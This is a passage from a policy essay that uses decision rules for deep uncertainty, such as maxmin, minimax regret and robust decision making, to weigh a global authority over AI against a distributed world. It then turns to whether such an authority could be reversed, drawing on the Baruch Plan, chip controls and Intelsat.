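Caplan had defended such figures in advance. If someone calls two risks "serious", nobody can tell which worries them more, but it is clear if they put one at 2% and the other at 0.1%. People who state a probability also have to revise it when they learn something new. He added that people should not take a danger less seriously because it is hard to measure. A scientist would rather lose one point of IQ, which tests can measure quite accurately, than lose their creativity, which tests cannot measure well.

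This is a good reason to state figures, but it does not make them reliable enough for a close decision. In the main example, the controller is better if q is 10% and worse if q is 12%, and no available evidence could distinguish between the two. Expected value is more useful when the answer is the same for every reasonable figure. When the answer changes, people may do better with rules that use a range of probabilities.

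Cremer and Kemp also argue that the numbers can hide moral assumptions. Researchers have to decide what counts as valuable before they calculate anything, and many in this field value a vast technological future that most people may not want. These assumptions are visible in the controller model because anyone can replace Vs and Vb with their own figures. But each is still a single number for all of humanity. If half the world would regard life under the controller as a great loss and the other half would hardly notice, we can't calculate whose view should count. Cremer and Kemp want people to decide that through democratic deliberation.

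The case for reducing AI risk can be made without giving any weight to distant generations, as the economist Charles Jones (2025) did in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American officials typically value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones found that spending at least 1% of national output every year to reduce AI risk would be justified in most of the cases he considered. The main exceptions were cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

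His result supports spending money on safety, which a distributed world can also do. If P were 1%, a controller that made the future even 2% worse would lose more expected value than it gained, but a well-run research programme could still be worth its cost. Comparing only two options can make a controller look better than it is, because a measure with smaller downsides might remove part of the same risk.

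Another objection is that expected value can let very small probabilities of extreme outcomes dominate a decision, which philosophers call fanaticism. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises a man 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man is almost certain that this is a lie, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. The same problem can arise with Bostrom's argument that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain, because so many people could live in the future. Cremer and Kemp say there are good reasons to defend fanaticism, but they would prefer a threshold of plausibility below which people ignore a risk.

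The size of the future does not distort the choice between a controller and a distributed world in this way. If the future could contain a trillion times as many people, the value of a good outcome would rise a trillionfold in both worlds, and the comparison would stay the same. The probabilities in the example are not tiny either. Fanaticism could still arise through Vb. A one in 10,000 chance of a controlled future 10,000 times as bad as a good future is good would subtract 1 from the controller's expected value and make it worse than certain extinction. Limiting how good or bad a future can be would prevent this, but people who believe suffering has no upper limit will not accept a limit on the bad side.

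Perhaps the most practical of Cremer and Kemp's concerns is one that Caplan shares, that fear of a catastrophe can itself make a bad government more likely. Greater fears help leaders to justify stronger emergency powers, which often become permanent. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions supported years of mass surveillance. The threat of sudden nuclear war gave the American president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. (Governments that were badly prepared might both suffer more deaths and need more powers, so the powers may not have caused the deaths.)

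If they are right, q depends partly on how large people *believe* P to be. Suppose q is always half of what people believe P to be. If people correctly believe that P is 20%, q is 10%, as in the main example. If they believe that P is 50%, q rises to 25% and the controller is worth only about 0.68. If P really is 50%, that is still better than the distributed world, which is then worth 0.50. But if P is really 20%, the distributed world is worth 0.80, and people have set up the controller because they overestimated the danger.

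## What rules for deep uncertainty say

Nobody can calculate the expected value of a global authority over AI with much confidence, because experts disagree widely about P (the probability of an AI catastrophe without a controller) and nobody seems to have estimated q (the probability that the controller turns bad). This is deep uncertainty, in which people can justify at best a range of probabilities for the outcomes.

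*Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), describes a scale of uncertainty that engineers and policy analysts use. At the top, people know the probabilities, as with dice. Lower down, they can list what might happen but cannot say how likely it is. Lower still, they have no good basis even for the list, and at the bottom they do not know what they do not know. Some ways a controller could fail are fairly easy to list, but such a body has never existed, and it might fail in a way that nobody has thought of and that a range of probabilities would therefore not cover.

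Some philosophers, such as John Broome on climate policy, advise guessing the probabilities as well as possible and then maximizing expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad see a danger in this, because the policy that is best on one guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. A robust decision rule is meant to avoid this danger by picking an option that does acceptably across many probabilities or scenarios, rather than the one that does best under a single estimate.

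### The example with ranges

In the main example, P was 20% and q was 10%. Suppose instead that P could be anything from 5% to 50% and q anything from 5% to 40%, in any combination. These ranges are illustrations, not estimates. As before, a good distributed future is worth 1, a good controlled future is worth 0.9, and both extinction and a bad controlled future are worth 0. The controller has no leaks.

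| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed world | 0.50 (if P is 50%) | 0.95 (if P is 5%) |
| Controller | 0.54 (if q is 40%) | 0.855 (if q is 5%) |

If one option had the higher expected value throughout the range, people would not need another rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper in economic theory, calls such a choice "objectively rational". Neither option qualifies here. The controller is better when P is greater than 0.1 + 0.9q, which is true for every q in the range if P is above 46% and for none if P is below 14.5%. Between those values of P, the better option depends on q.

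Research on P could therefore settle the question by itself if it showed that P was very high or very low. Knowing q exactly would not settle it, because the controller would still be better for some values of P in the range and worse for others.

### Maximin and maxmin expected utility

The maximin rule ignores probabilities and favours the option whose worst outcome is less bad. The worst outcome is extinction in a distributed world, which counts as 0, and a bad controlled future under a controller without leaks, which is worth Vb. The choice therefore depends only on whether a bad controlled future is better or worse than extinction. In the example the two are equal, so the rule gives a tie.

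Maximin would give the same answer if the chance of extinction were one in a billion. If a leak is possible, however unlikely, extinction can happen under both options, so maximin can never favour the controller.

Maxmin expected utility is less extreme because it uses probabilities, though a set of them instead of just one. (Utility is the value a decision-maker places on an outcome.) The decision-maker calculates each option's expected utility under every probability in the set and chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. In the example, that option is the controller, whose lowest expected utility is 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the alternative.

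Economists developed the rule partly to explain a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely.

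The maxmin rule fits both choices. The chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two-thirds, so the worst-case chance of winning is one-third for a bet on red and zero for a bet on black. It is two-thirds for a bet on "black or yellow" and one-third for a bet on "red or yellow".

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its foundations in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). They proved that someone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they had a set of probabilities in mind and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility across that set. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either, because the mixture may work as a hedge. Another is that mixing both options, in the same proportion, with something whose value is certain must not change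 which one the person prefers.

The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, but it does not establish which probabilities belong in the set or that people ought to dislike uncertainty as much as the rule requires.

### Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The decision-maker picks a weight a between 0 and 1 and scores each option by

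a × (best case) + (1 − a) × (worst case).

Applied to expected values, this gives 0.50 + 0.45a for the distributed world and 0.54 + 0.315a for the controller. The scores are equal when a is about 0.30. The distributed world scores higher only above that, because its best case is better. Setting a to zero gives the maxmin rule. Hurwicz's rule assumes that a single number can express how optimistic a decision-maker should be, and the evidence about AI doesn't determine that number.

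Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, favours the option whose largest regret is smallest. For given values of P and q, an option's regret is the expected value of the best available option minus its own.

The controller's maximum regret is 0.41. It occurs if P is 5% and q is 40%, when the controller gives an expected value of 0.54 and the distributed world would have given 0.95. The distributed world's maximum regret is 0.355. It occurs if P is 50% and q is 5%, when the distributed world gives 0.50 and the controller would have given 0.855. Minimax regret therefore favours the distributed world. Some analysts measure regret as a share of the best result available, which brings the two maximums closer together, at 43% for the controller and 42% for the distributed world.

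The maxmin rule and minimax regret disagree because they treat missed opportunities differently. The maxmin rule compares options only by their worst cases, so it makes no difference that a distributed world might have been worth 0.95. Under minimax regret, that missed opportunity is the main argument against the controller.

All these rules use only the ends of the ranges. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss an older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, that uses the whole range. It favours the option that is best for the largest share of the possible probabilities. In the example, the distributed world is better in 56% of the range and the controller in 44%.

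The table shows which option each rule favours for three values of Vb, with the controller's figure first in each pair of numbers.

| Rule | Vb = 0.3 | Vb = 0 | Vb = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Controller | Tie | Distributed world |
| Maxmin expected utility | Controller (0.66 against 0.50) | Controller (0.54 against 0.50) | Distributed world (0.14 against 0.50) |
| Hurwicz's rule | Controller if a is below 0.67 | Controller if a is below 0.30 | Distributed world for every a |
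| Minimax regret | Controller (0.29 against 0.37) | Distributed world (0.41 against 0.355) | Distributed world (0.81 against 0.305) |
| Domain criterion | Controller (59% of the range) | Distributed world (56%) | Distributed world (84%) |

Every rule favours the distributed world if Vb is −1, and nearly every rule favours the controller if Vb is 0.3. The rules disagree most when a bad controller is about as bad as extinction, so people arguing about which rule to use may make more progress by first discussing how bad a bad controller would be.

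### Aversion to risk

Disliking risk is different from being unsure of the probabilities. For example, someone who refuses to bet $100 on a fair coin may dislike risk but knows the probabilities exactly. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) argues that a rational choice depends on how much a person values each outcome, how likely the outcomes are, and the person's attitude to risk.

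Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome, because the person is certain to get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting it. If the weight equals the probability, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability, for example by squaring it.

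In one of Buchak's examples, a man chooses between a dull, secure job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so it is very slightly better than the job. If he squares the probabilities, it is worth

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10,

and he should take the job.

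We can apply the same method to the main example's base numbers, where P is 20% and q is 10%. The distributed world has an 80% chance of a future worth 1, so its risk-weighted value is 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. The controller has a 90% chance of a future worth 0.9, so its risk-weighted value is 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729. The two options have almost equal expected values, but a cautious person prefers the controller by a clear margin because it is half as likely to end in the worst outcome.

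If Vb is −1, the controller's worst outcome is much worse, and its risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.9² × 1.9 = 0.539, below the distributed world's 0.64. Expected value also favours the distributed world in this case.

Caution still makes people more willing to accept a doubtful controller in both cases. With P at 20%, the highest acceptable q rises from about 11% to 16% if Vb is 0, and from about 5% to 7% if Vb is −1. A person who enjoys risk might use the square root of the probability instead of the square. That person would prefer the distributed world even if Vb were 0, valuing it at 0.89 and central control at 0.85.

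Critics object that people who follow Buchak's theory can accept a sure loss or turn down a sure gain. She argues that this does not show they are irrational. But her theory is about individuals, who differ in how much risk they will accept. A controller would bind all of them, so somebody would have to decide whose attitude to risk it should follow.

### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about probabilities. The maxmin rule is all-or-nothing because it counts only the worst probability. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) presents a rule in which the dislike of ambiguity can be weak or strong.

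In their model, the decision-maker first calculates an option's expected utility under each set of probabilities that might be correct. The decision-maker then applies a function φ to each result. This function bends downwards for someone who dislikes ambiguity, so a bad result lowers the option's overall value more than an equally large good result raises it. Finally, the decision-maker averages the transformed results, weighting each by how likely its set of probabilities is to be correct.

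Suppose P is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, and q is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. Someone with no aversion to ambiguity averages the expected values and prefers the distributed world, by 0.725 to about 0.70. If φ is the logarithm, which expresses mild aversion, the distributed world is still better, equivalent to a guaranteed 0.689 against 0.679 for the controller. If φ(x) is −1/x, which expresses stronger aversion, the controller is better, by 0.662 to 0.655. As the aversion grows without limit, the model approaches the maxmin rule, as Klibanoff and colleagues point out.

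The model usefully separates what people believe from how they feel about not knowing. Two governments could agree completely about the evidence on P and q and still choose differently because one dislikes ambiguity more. But the model also requires a probability for each set of probabilities. Someone who cannot say how likely an AI catastrophe is may also be unable to say how likely it is that P is 50%.

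### Robust decision making

Analysts at RAND, an American research organization, developed robust decision making (RDM) around 2000. It is a procedure for designing policies that uses computers to test them against a great many possible futures. RAND's Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computing is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

In an early example of this approach, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Robert Lempert studied whether governments should subsidize energy-saving technology in addition to taxing carbon.

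1. They built a computer model in which many different people and firms decide how much energy to use, and those decisions affect the economy and the climate.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity. A search program then picked 1,611 combinations to represent the possible futures.
4. They identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and measured each policy's regret in every future.
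5. They looked for the conditions under which each policy did well or badly. The tax and subsidy together could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and the new technology either became cheaper at scale or spread as people learned about it.
6. They searched the remaining possibilities for counterexamples. If analysts find any, they can design new policies and start again.

The last step lets planners use RDM to find new options as well as rank existing ones. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of planners who compare flood walls and learn from the first round of tests that they should consider a wall of a different shape.

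The main example is small enough to test in this way by hand. Varying P from 5% to 50% and q from 5% to 40%, both in steps of five percentage points, gives 80 futures. The distributed world is better in 44 of them and the controller in 36. Suppose an option fails if its regret is above 0.2. The controller then fails in 15 futures, all with q at 20% or more and P at 25% or less. The distributed world fails in 10, all with P at 35% or more and q at 20% or less. Analysts would next try to redesign the controller so that q was unlikely to reach 20%, or find safety measures for the distributed world that kept P below 35%, and then test the new versions.

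RDM does not require any particular rule for the final choice, but its users often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough in as many futures as possible. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable. In this comparison, the voters are sets of probabilities, and an option gets a vote from each set under which its expected value reaches some threshold.

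In the example, the better option depends on what expected value counts as good enough. With a threshold of 0.6, the controller meets it in 81% of its range and the distributed world in 78%. With a threshold of 0.7, the distributed world meets it in 56% of its range and the controller in 49%. The ranking reverses at about 0.63, and RDM leaves the choice of threshold to the decision-maker.

Counting shares of the range also seems to assume that every part of it is equally likely, which is the kind of probability judgment that people use RDM to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad take this problem seriously but think it may have an answer.

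### Uses in AI policy

Nobody appears to have published an RDM study of a global authority over AI, or a complete one of any other AI policy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends the method to think tanks that work on AI. Its author was not aware of anyone using it for AI governance. Under the proposal, think tanks would test their plans against tens of thousands of futures. In its example, a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan, the outcome would depend on whether the chip factories survived, whether the United States had built its own, and what the Dutch government decided about exporting chip-making machines, among many other things. These factors soon combine into more scenarios than the two or three that planners usually write.

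The author also warns that if several think tanks adapted the same basic model, they might all overlook the same thing, whereas groups that plan separately are less likely to fail together.

Two other papers from 2026 recommend that governments use parts of the approach. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that a broad set of AI emergencies would call for far more preparations than any government could afford. It advises governments to choose preparations that would be useful in many futures, along with cheap protection against the worst ones, and mentions RDM as a way to do this. It warns that without such a process, governments may just react to whichever risk is in the news.

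*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises officials to use forecasts to build a range of scenarios instead of planning around one date. It also recommends deciding in advance which events would make them change their plans. Its examples include AI that can complete weeks-long software projects without help and AI that does more than half of AI research.

These papers are about preparing for emergencies, where a government can usually replace a bad plan after the next test. If nobody could remove a controller once it was built, planners using RDM would have to do their learning and revising beforehand.

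### The precautionary principle

Many governments have accepted one rule for acting under uncertainty, the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle also appears in treaties on climate change, biodiversity and chemicals.

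*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), argues that the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Scientists disagree about whether the threat is real, but by the time they had proof, it might be too late. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators in 1991, when small island states made the same argument about climate change.

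Lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. The weakest form only permits governments to regulate before there is proof of harm. A stronger form, which Druzin and colleagues support, obliges them to. The strongest form reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone planning a potentially dangerous activity must first show that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues want to apply this form to AI developers, though they concede that it does not yet have enough international support. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof.

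Opponents of a global authority can also use the precautionary principle. A permanent world dictatorship would be serious and irreversible damage too, and nobody can prove that a global authority would not lead to one. If AI developers have to show that their systems cannot escape control, the authority's founders should have to show that nobody can capture it. Neither group could do so today. The strongest form of the principle would therefore forbid building either superintelligence or an authority strong enough to stop it.

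The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle could be paralysing, because there are risks in regulation, in inaction "and every step in between". Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein accepts a narrower version, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. He thinks that when people face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign a probability to it, regulators should allow a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest measures that will work.

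This is a good answer to critics who say that regulating AI would slow innovation, because slower innovation is not a catastrophe. It does not help much with the choice between a controller and a distributed world, since either could end in catastrophe. Regulators would again have to ask how likely each catastrophe is and how much harm a bad controller would do.

Precaution is a clearer guide to smaller steps. Druzin and colleagues ask states to regulate AI and cooperate with one another, but do not call for a central controller. National licensing rules and shared information about accidents would reduce P somewhat without giving anyone the means to rule the world. People who fear a dictatorship therefore have little reason to invoke precaution against these measures.

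### Objections to robust rules

Critics often complain that the result depends on a range that somebody has to choose. In the example, lowering the top of P's range from 50% to 45% raises the distributed world's worst case to 0.55, and the maxmin rule then favours it over the controller. Raising the top of q's range from 40% to 45% has the same effect. Minimax regret switches the other way, to the controller, if the bottom of P's range rises from 5% to 11%. A survey of experts could not fix the ends of the ranges precisely enough to rule out changes this small.

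Mogensen and Thorstad add that the maxmin rule and Hurwicz's rule give too much weight to extreme probabilities. They imagine two tax policies that do equally well in the best case and equally badly in the worst, but one does much better in moderate conditions. That policy is surely the better choice, yet both rules rank the two as equal. If the other policy were slightly better in the extreme cases, both rules could even rank it higher.

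Defenders can reply that a single estimate is a range of zero width, which is even harder to justify. The smooth model and robust satisficing also take moderate probabilities into account. Analysts can publish their chosen range and the points at which the result changes, such as the 45% above, so that readers can decide whether they believe the true value is higher or lower.

The range can also include implausible combinations of values. The example lets any value of P go with any value of q, but Cremer and Kemp's concern about emergency powers suggests the two may rise together. Suppose q rises steadily from 5% to 40% as P rises from 5% to 50%. The largest regret then falls from 0.41 to 0.095 for the controller and from 0.355 to 0.04 for the distributed world. Minimax regret still favours the distributed world, but a wrong choice in either direction would do much less harm.

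There is also little evidence that robust rules lead to better decisions about the distant future. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM is too new for anyone to have seen the long-term results of policies chosen with it. Researchers have instead studied whether officials find it useful. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether it seems reasonable in itself.

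Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others, because regret depends on what else was available. Suppose that someone proposes a policy worth 0.95 if P is exactly 50% and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 0.95, so it would not be chosen. But adding it raises the largest regret of the distributed world from 0.355 to 0.45 and leaves the controller's at 0.41, so the controller now ranks higher. A diplomat who wanted a controller could therefore manipulate the result by proposing a useless policy.

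The economist Klaus Nehring defends this kind of dependence. He argues that people who face ambiguity should aim for robustness, and that a robust choice properly depends on context, even if it breaks the usual consistency rules. His view is plausible when the extra option is serious, because that option shows what people would be giving up. It is harder to accept when the option is useless, and a negotiator who suspected it had been added as a trick would have good reason to remove it before anyone calculated regret.

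Finally, people who use robust rules may not stick to their plans. With Ellsberg's urn, someone who follows the maxmin rule prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow" before the draw. Suppose a friend then looks at the ball and says that it is not yellow. The choice is now between black and red. The worst-case chance of winning is zero with black and still one-third with red, so the person wants to switch to red. They want to switch even though the friend has ruled out only a yellow ball, which would have won either bet.

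One usual reply is to choose a complete plan at the start and keep to it, which works only if something stops people from changing their minds. The other is to choose the set of probabilities so that the conflict cannot arise. Economists know how to do this for the maxmin rule if the decision-maker knows in advance what information will arrive and when. But it can mean adding probabilities that make no sense. For the urn, the set would have to include the possibility that all 90 balls are red, although everyone knows only 30 are.

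Governments might agree to create a controller on condition that they review it after ten years and close it if AI turns out to be less dangerous than they feared. If they follow the maxmin rule, they may intend to close it in that case, but then find at the review that the same rule requires them to keep it.

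## Whether the authority can be limited, postponed or reversed

Governments have options besides a permanent authority and none at all. They could wait until they know more, build a weaker authority, or build a strong one that closes on a fixed date. These options help only if somebody still has the power to change course later.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can undervalue waiting when one choice is irreversible. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the argument with a tract of land that its owner can develop or preserve in each of two periods, where development is permanent. The owner doesn't yet know how much either use will be worth in the second period, but will find out before deciding what to do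 then.

Let D be the second-period benefit of development and N the second-period benefit of preservation, and let E stand for an expected value. A simple analysis credits an owner who waits with the larger of E[D] and E[N]. But the owner can look at the facts before choosing, so waiting is worth

E[max(D, N)],

which is the average of whichever use turns out better. This is never less than the larger of the two separate averages, and it is more if the new information could change the owner's choice. The difference is the option value. It exists even for an owner who does not mind risk.

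In the main example, suppose q is still 10% but P is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, which averages 20%. Installing the controller now is worth 0.81, and a permanently distributed world is worth 0.80. If governments could find out P first, they would stay distributed if it were 5%, which is worth 0.95, and install the controller if it were 35%, which is worth 0.81. Waiting is therefore worth 0.88 on average. Its option value is 0.07, seven times the gap between the two permanent choices.

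A singleton can by definition block its own removal, so installing one gives up this option. If governments could still shut the controller down, they could install it now and shut it down if P turned out to be 5%. That plan is worth about 0.83 if the entire 10% risk of a bad controller arises when it is founded. The power to shut it down would probably also lower q, which covers only bad controllers that nobody can correct.

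### What waiting can cost

In Fisher's example, preserving the land keeps both uses available. A distributed world keeps both options open less reliably, because it could end in extinction before anyone learns P. Irreversible costs on both sides are common in cost-benefit analysis. The OECD mentions investment in fishing fleets, which owners cannot easily convert to another use.

Suppose that waiting adds to the risk of an AI catastrophe. In the example, waiting is better than installing the controller now only if the added risk is below about 8%. If that risk is 1% a year, governments could wait up to about eight years for the information.

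Governments may also lose the chance to set up an authority while they wait. If there is a 50% chance that they can no longer create one when they find they need it, waiting is worth 0.84. If there is also a 5% risk of catastrophe during the wait, the value of waiting falls to just under 0.80, and setting up the authority now is slightly better. With only one of these problems, waiting would still be better.

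Waiting is also pointless if no useful information arrives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. It adds that delay would make control more intrusive. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, an authority has to restrict the use of trained systems as well as training, and it has more chips to find. A controller created late might therefore have a higher q than one created early.

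One way to keep the option open is to prepare the means of control without using them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI worldwide. They want an eventual halt, but argue that even people who disagree should want humanity to be able to stop. Such a switch would restrict freedom less than a controller in full operation. People seeking power would still have reason to seize it, and Barnett and Scher list how to protect it from power grabs as an open research question.

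### Strength and removability

The main objection to a strong but removable authority is a dilemma:

1. To stop every dangerous AI project, an authority must be able to overcome the resistance of the strongest state.
2. If it can do that, it can also prevent states from dissolving it.
3. If states can dissolve it, a state that wants superintelligence can defy it.
4. An authority is therefore either impossible to remove or unable to stop some of the projects it exists to stop.

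An authority that can overcome any one state may still be unable to overcome all of them together. Imagine ten states, each with a strength of 1, and an authority with a strength of 3. It can defeat any single state, but any four can defeat it. This check is weaker if power is unequal. Suppose one state has a strength of 6 and the other nine have 4 between them. An authority that can overcome the strongest state is then also stronger than the other nine combined, so they could remove it only with that state's help. AI is closer to this case, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else.

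The power to stop AI might also be of little use for anything else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions proposals in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would create no armed agency that later had to be dissolved. But states would have to install the locks in every important data centre, and once their economies depended on AI, a state could blackmail its partners by threatening to withhold its key.

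An authority that states can dissolve together could still bind each of them individually. For example, a treaty could let two-thirds of its members close the authority but forbid any single member to leave. The authority could then restrain one reckless government, though not a large majority that wanted to race. That limit may be acceptable if states race mainly because they fear one another, since most would then prefer to keep the restraint.

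Real treaties are usually easier to leave. Finke examined the exit terms of nuclear, biological, naval and environmental agreements and found that these terms mainly deal with states that want to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one country's notice could end the limits on warships for all parties, and Japan gave that notice. Of the roughly 190 parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. States seldom use a right to leave, but those that do may be the ones it is most important to restrain.

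The dilemma therefore does not hold for every possible authority. It nearly holds when one or two states have most of the power and each would have to agree to limits on itself.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and proposed international control of nuclear energy. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had drafted a plan for an International Atomic Development Authority. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the authority would have owned and controlled all the "dangerous" parts of the nuclear fuel cycle, including uranium mines and enrichment plants.

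Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN, made it stricter. Under his version, countries that broke the rules would face sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would begin destroying its bombs only after the plan was in operation (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). The Soviet Union rejected this and proposed complete disarmament first and international control afterwards. According to *Time*, it also objected that inspection was incompatible with national security.

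A veto would have let the Soviet Union defy the authority, but without one it would have had to obey a body in which it expected the United States to have an unfair advantage. The two countries disagreed about timing for a similar reason. If the Americans disarmed first, the Soviets could secretly continue their bomb programme, and if the Soviets accepted control first, the Americans could keep their bombs.

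Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call its failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control, and the Soviet Union was building its own bomb with information from spies at Los Alamos. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the first Soviet test in 1949 effectively ended the chance to create a central authority, which would mean the chance had lasted about four years.

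Humanity may have been lucky to avoid nuclear war without such an authority, so the absence of war does not show that one was unnecessary. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly thought there had been at least a one in three chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing firm conclusions from one case, and list differences between nuclear technology and AI. Private companies lead AI development, and violations would be harder to detect. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody has identified a similar limit to the military value of AI. A country with a lead in AI might therefore be less willing to give it up than the United States was to give up its nuclear lead in 1946.

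### Control through chips

The American planners hoped to control one scarce material, uranium. By the 1950s, prospectors had found that the ore was much more plentiful than people had believed, so an authority could no longer hope to control all the mines. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they gave it the more modest task of overseeing nuclear activity without owning it.

Advanced chips could serve the same purpose for AI, because training a leading system takes thousands of them and their supply chain is narrow. An authority that controlled only chips would not need to run armies or watch ordinary people.

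MIRI's draft agreement relies on this approach. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which took about four times the limit to train. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, advanced chips made by Nvidia, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

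Better algorithms would weaken these limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 after a little over four years, and its developer could train it without telling anyone. A single discovery could make the limits obsolete sooner. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress.

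This is why the draft also restricts AI research, including any that would undermine verification. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and proposes to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This goes further than counting chips, though it falls far short of watching everyone. Without these restrictions, the authority might eventually have to monitor home computers, which the draft says might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

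Control of chips could also become general power if most companies, hospitals and armies came to depend on AI, because whoever could switch off the chips could then bring a country to a standstill. Chip control is therefore most clearly a limited power while chips are scarce and the economy can run without AI, and both conditions may be temporary.

MIRI's researchers accept that their plan could help authoritarians, but they think a race would help authoritarians more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The main example omits this risk because it gives a distributed world no chance of permanent dictatorship. A 5% chance would reduce that world's value from 0.80 to 0.76. The risk from a halt may still be large, however. Barnett and Scher say that centralized control of chips poses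 "a major risk of authoritarian control" and leave open how governments could halt AI for decades without it. They suggest exploring ideas such as mutual deterrence and procedures that need several parties to act together.

### An authority with an end date

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends a temporary arrangement for an international project to build AGI, in case that project becomes a de facto world government. The members would have to renegotiate its rules after a set number of years. Designing such an institution is very hard, and people might do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

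The model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies formed in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1% of the votes but needed some support from its allies for important decisions. It got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the network away from an American company.

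The United States, Intelsat's strongest member, gave up its majority much as it had promised. But it had good reasons to keep its word, since it wanted to win friends during the Cold War and needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. The owner of a superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation.

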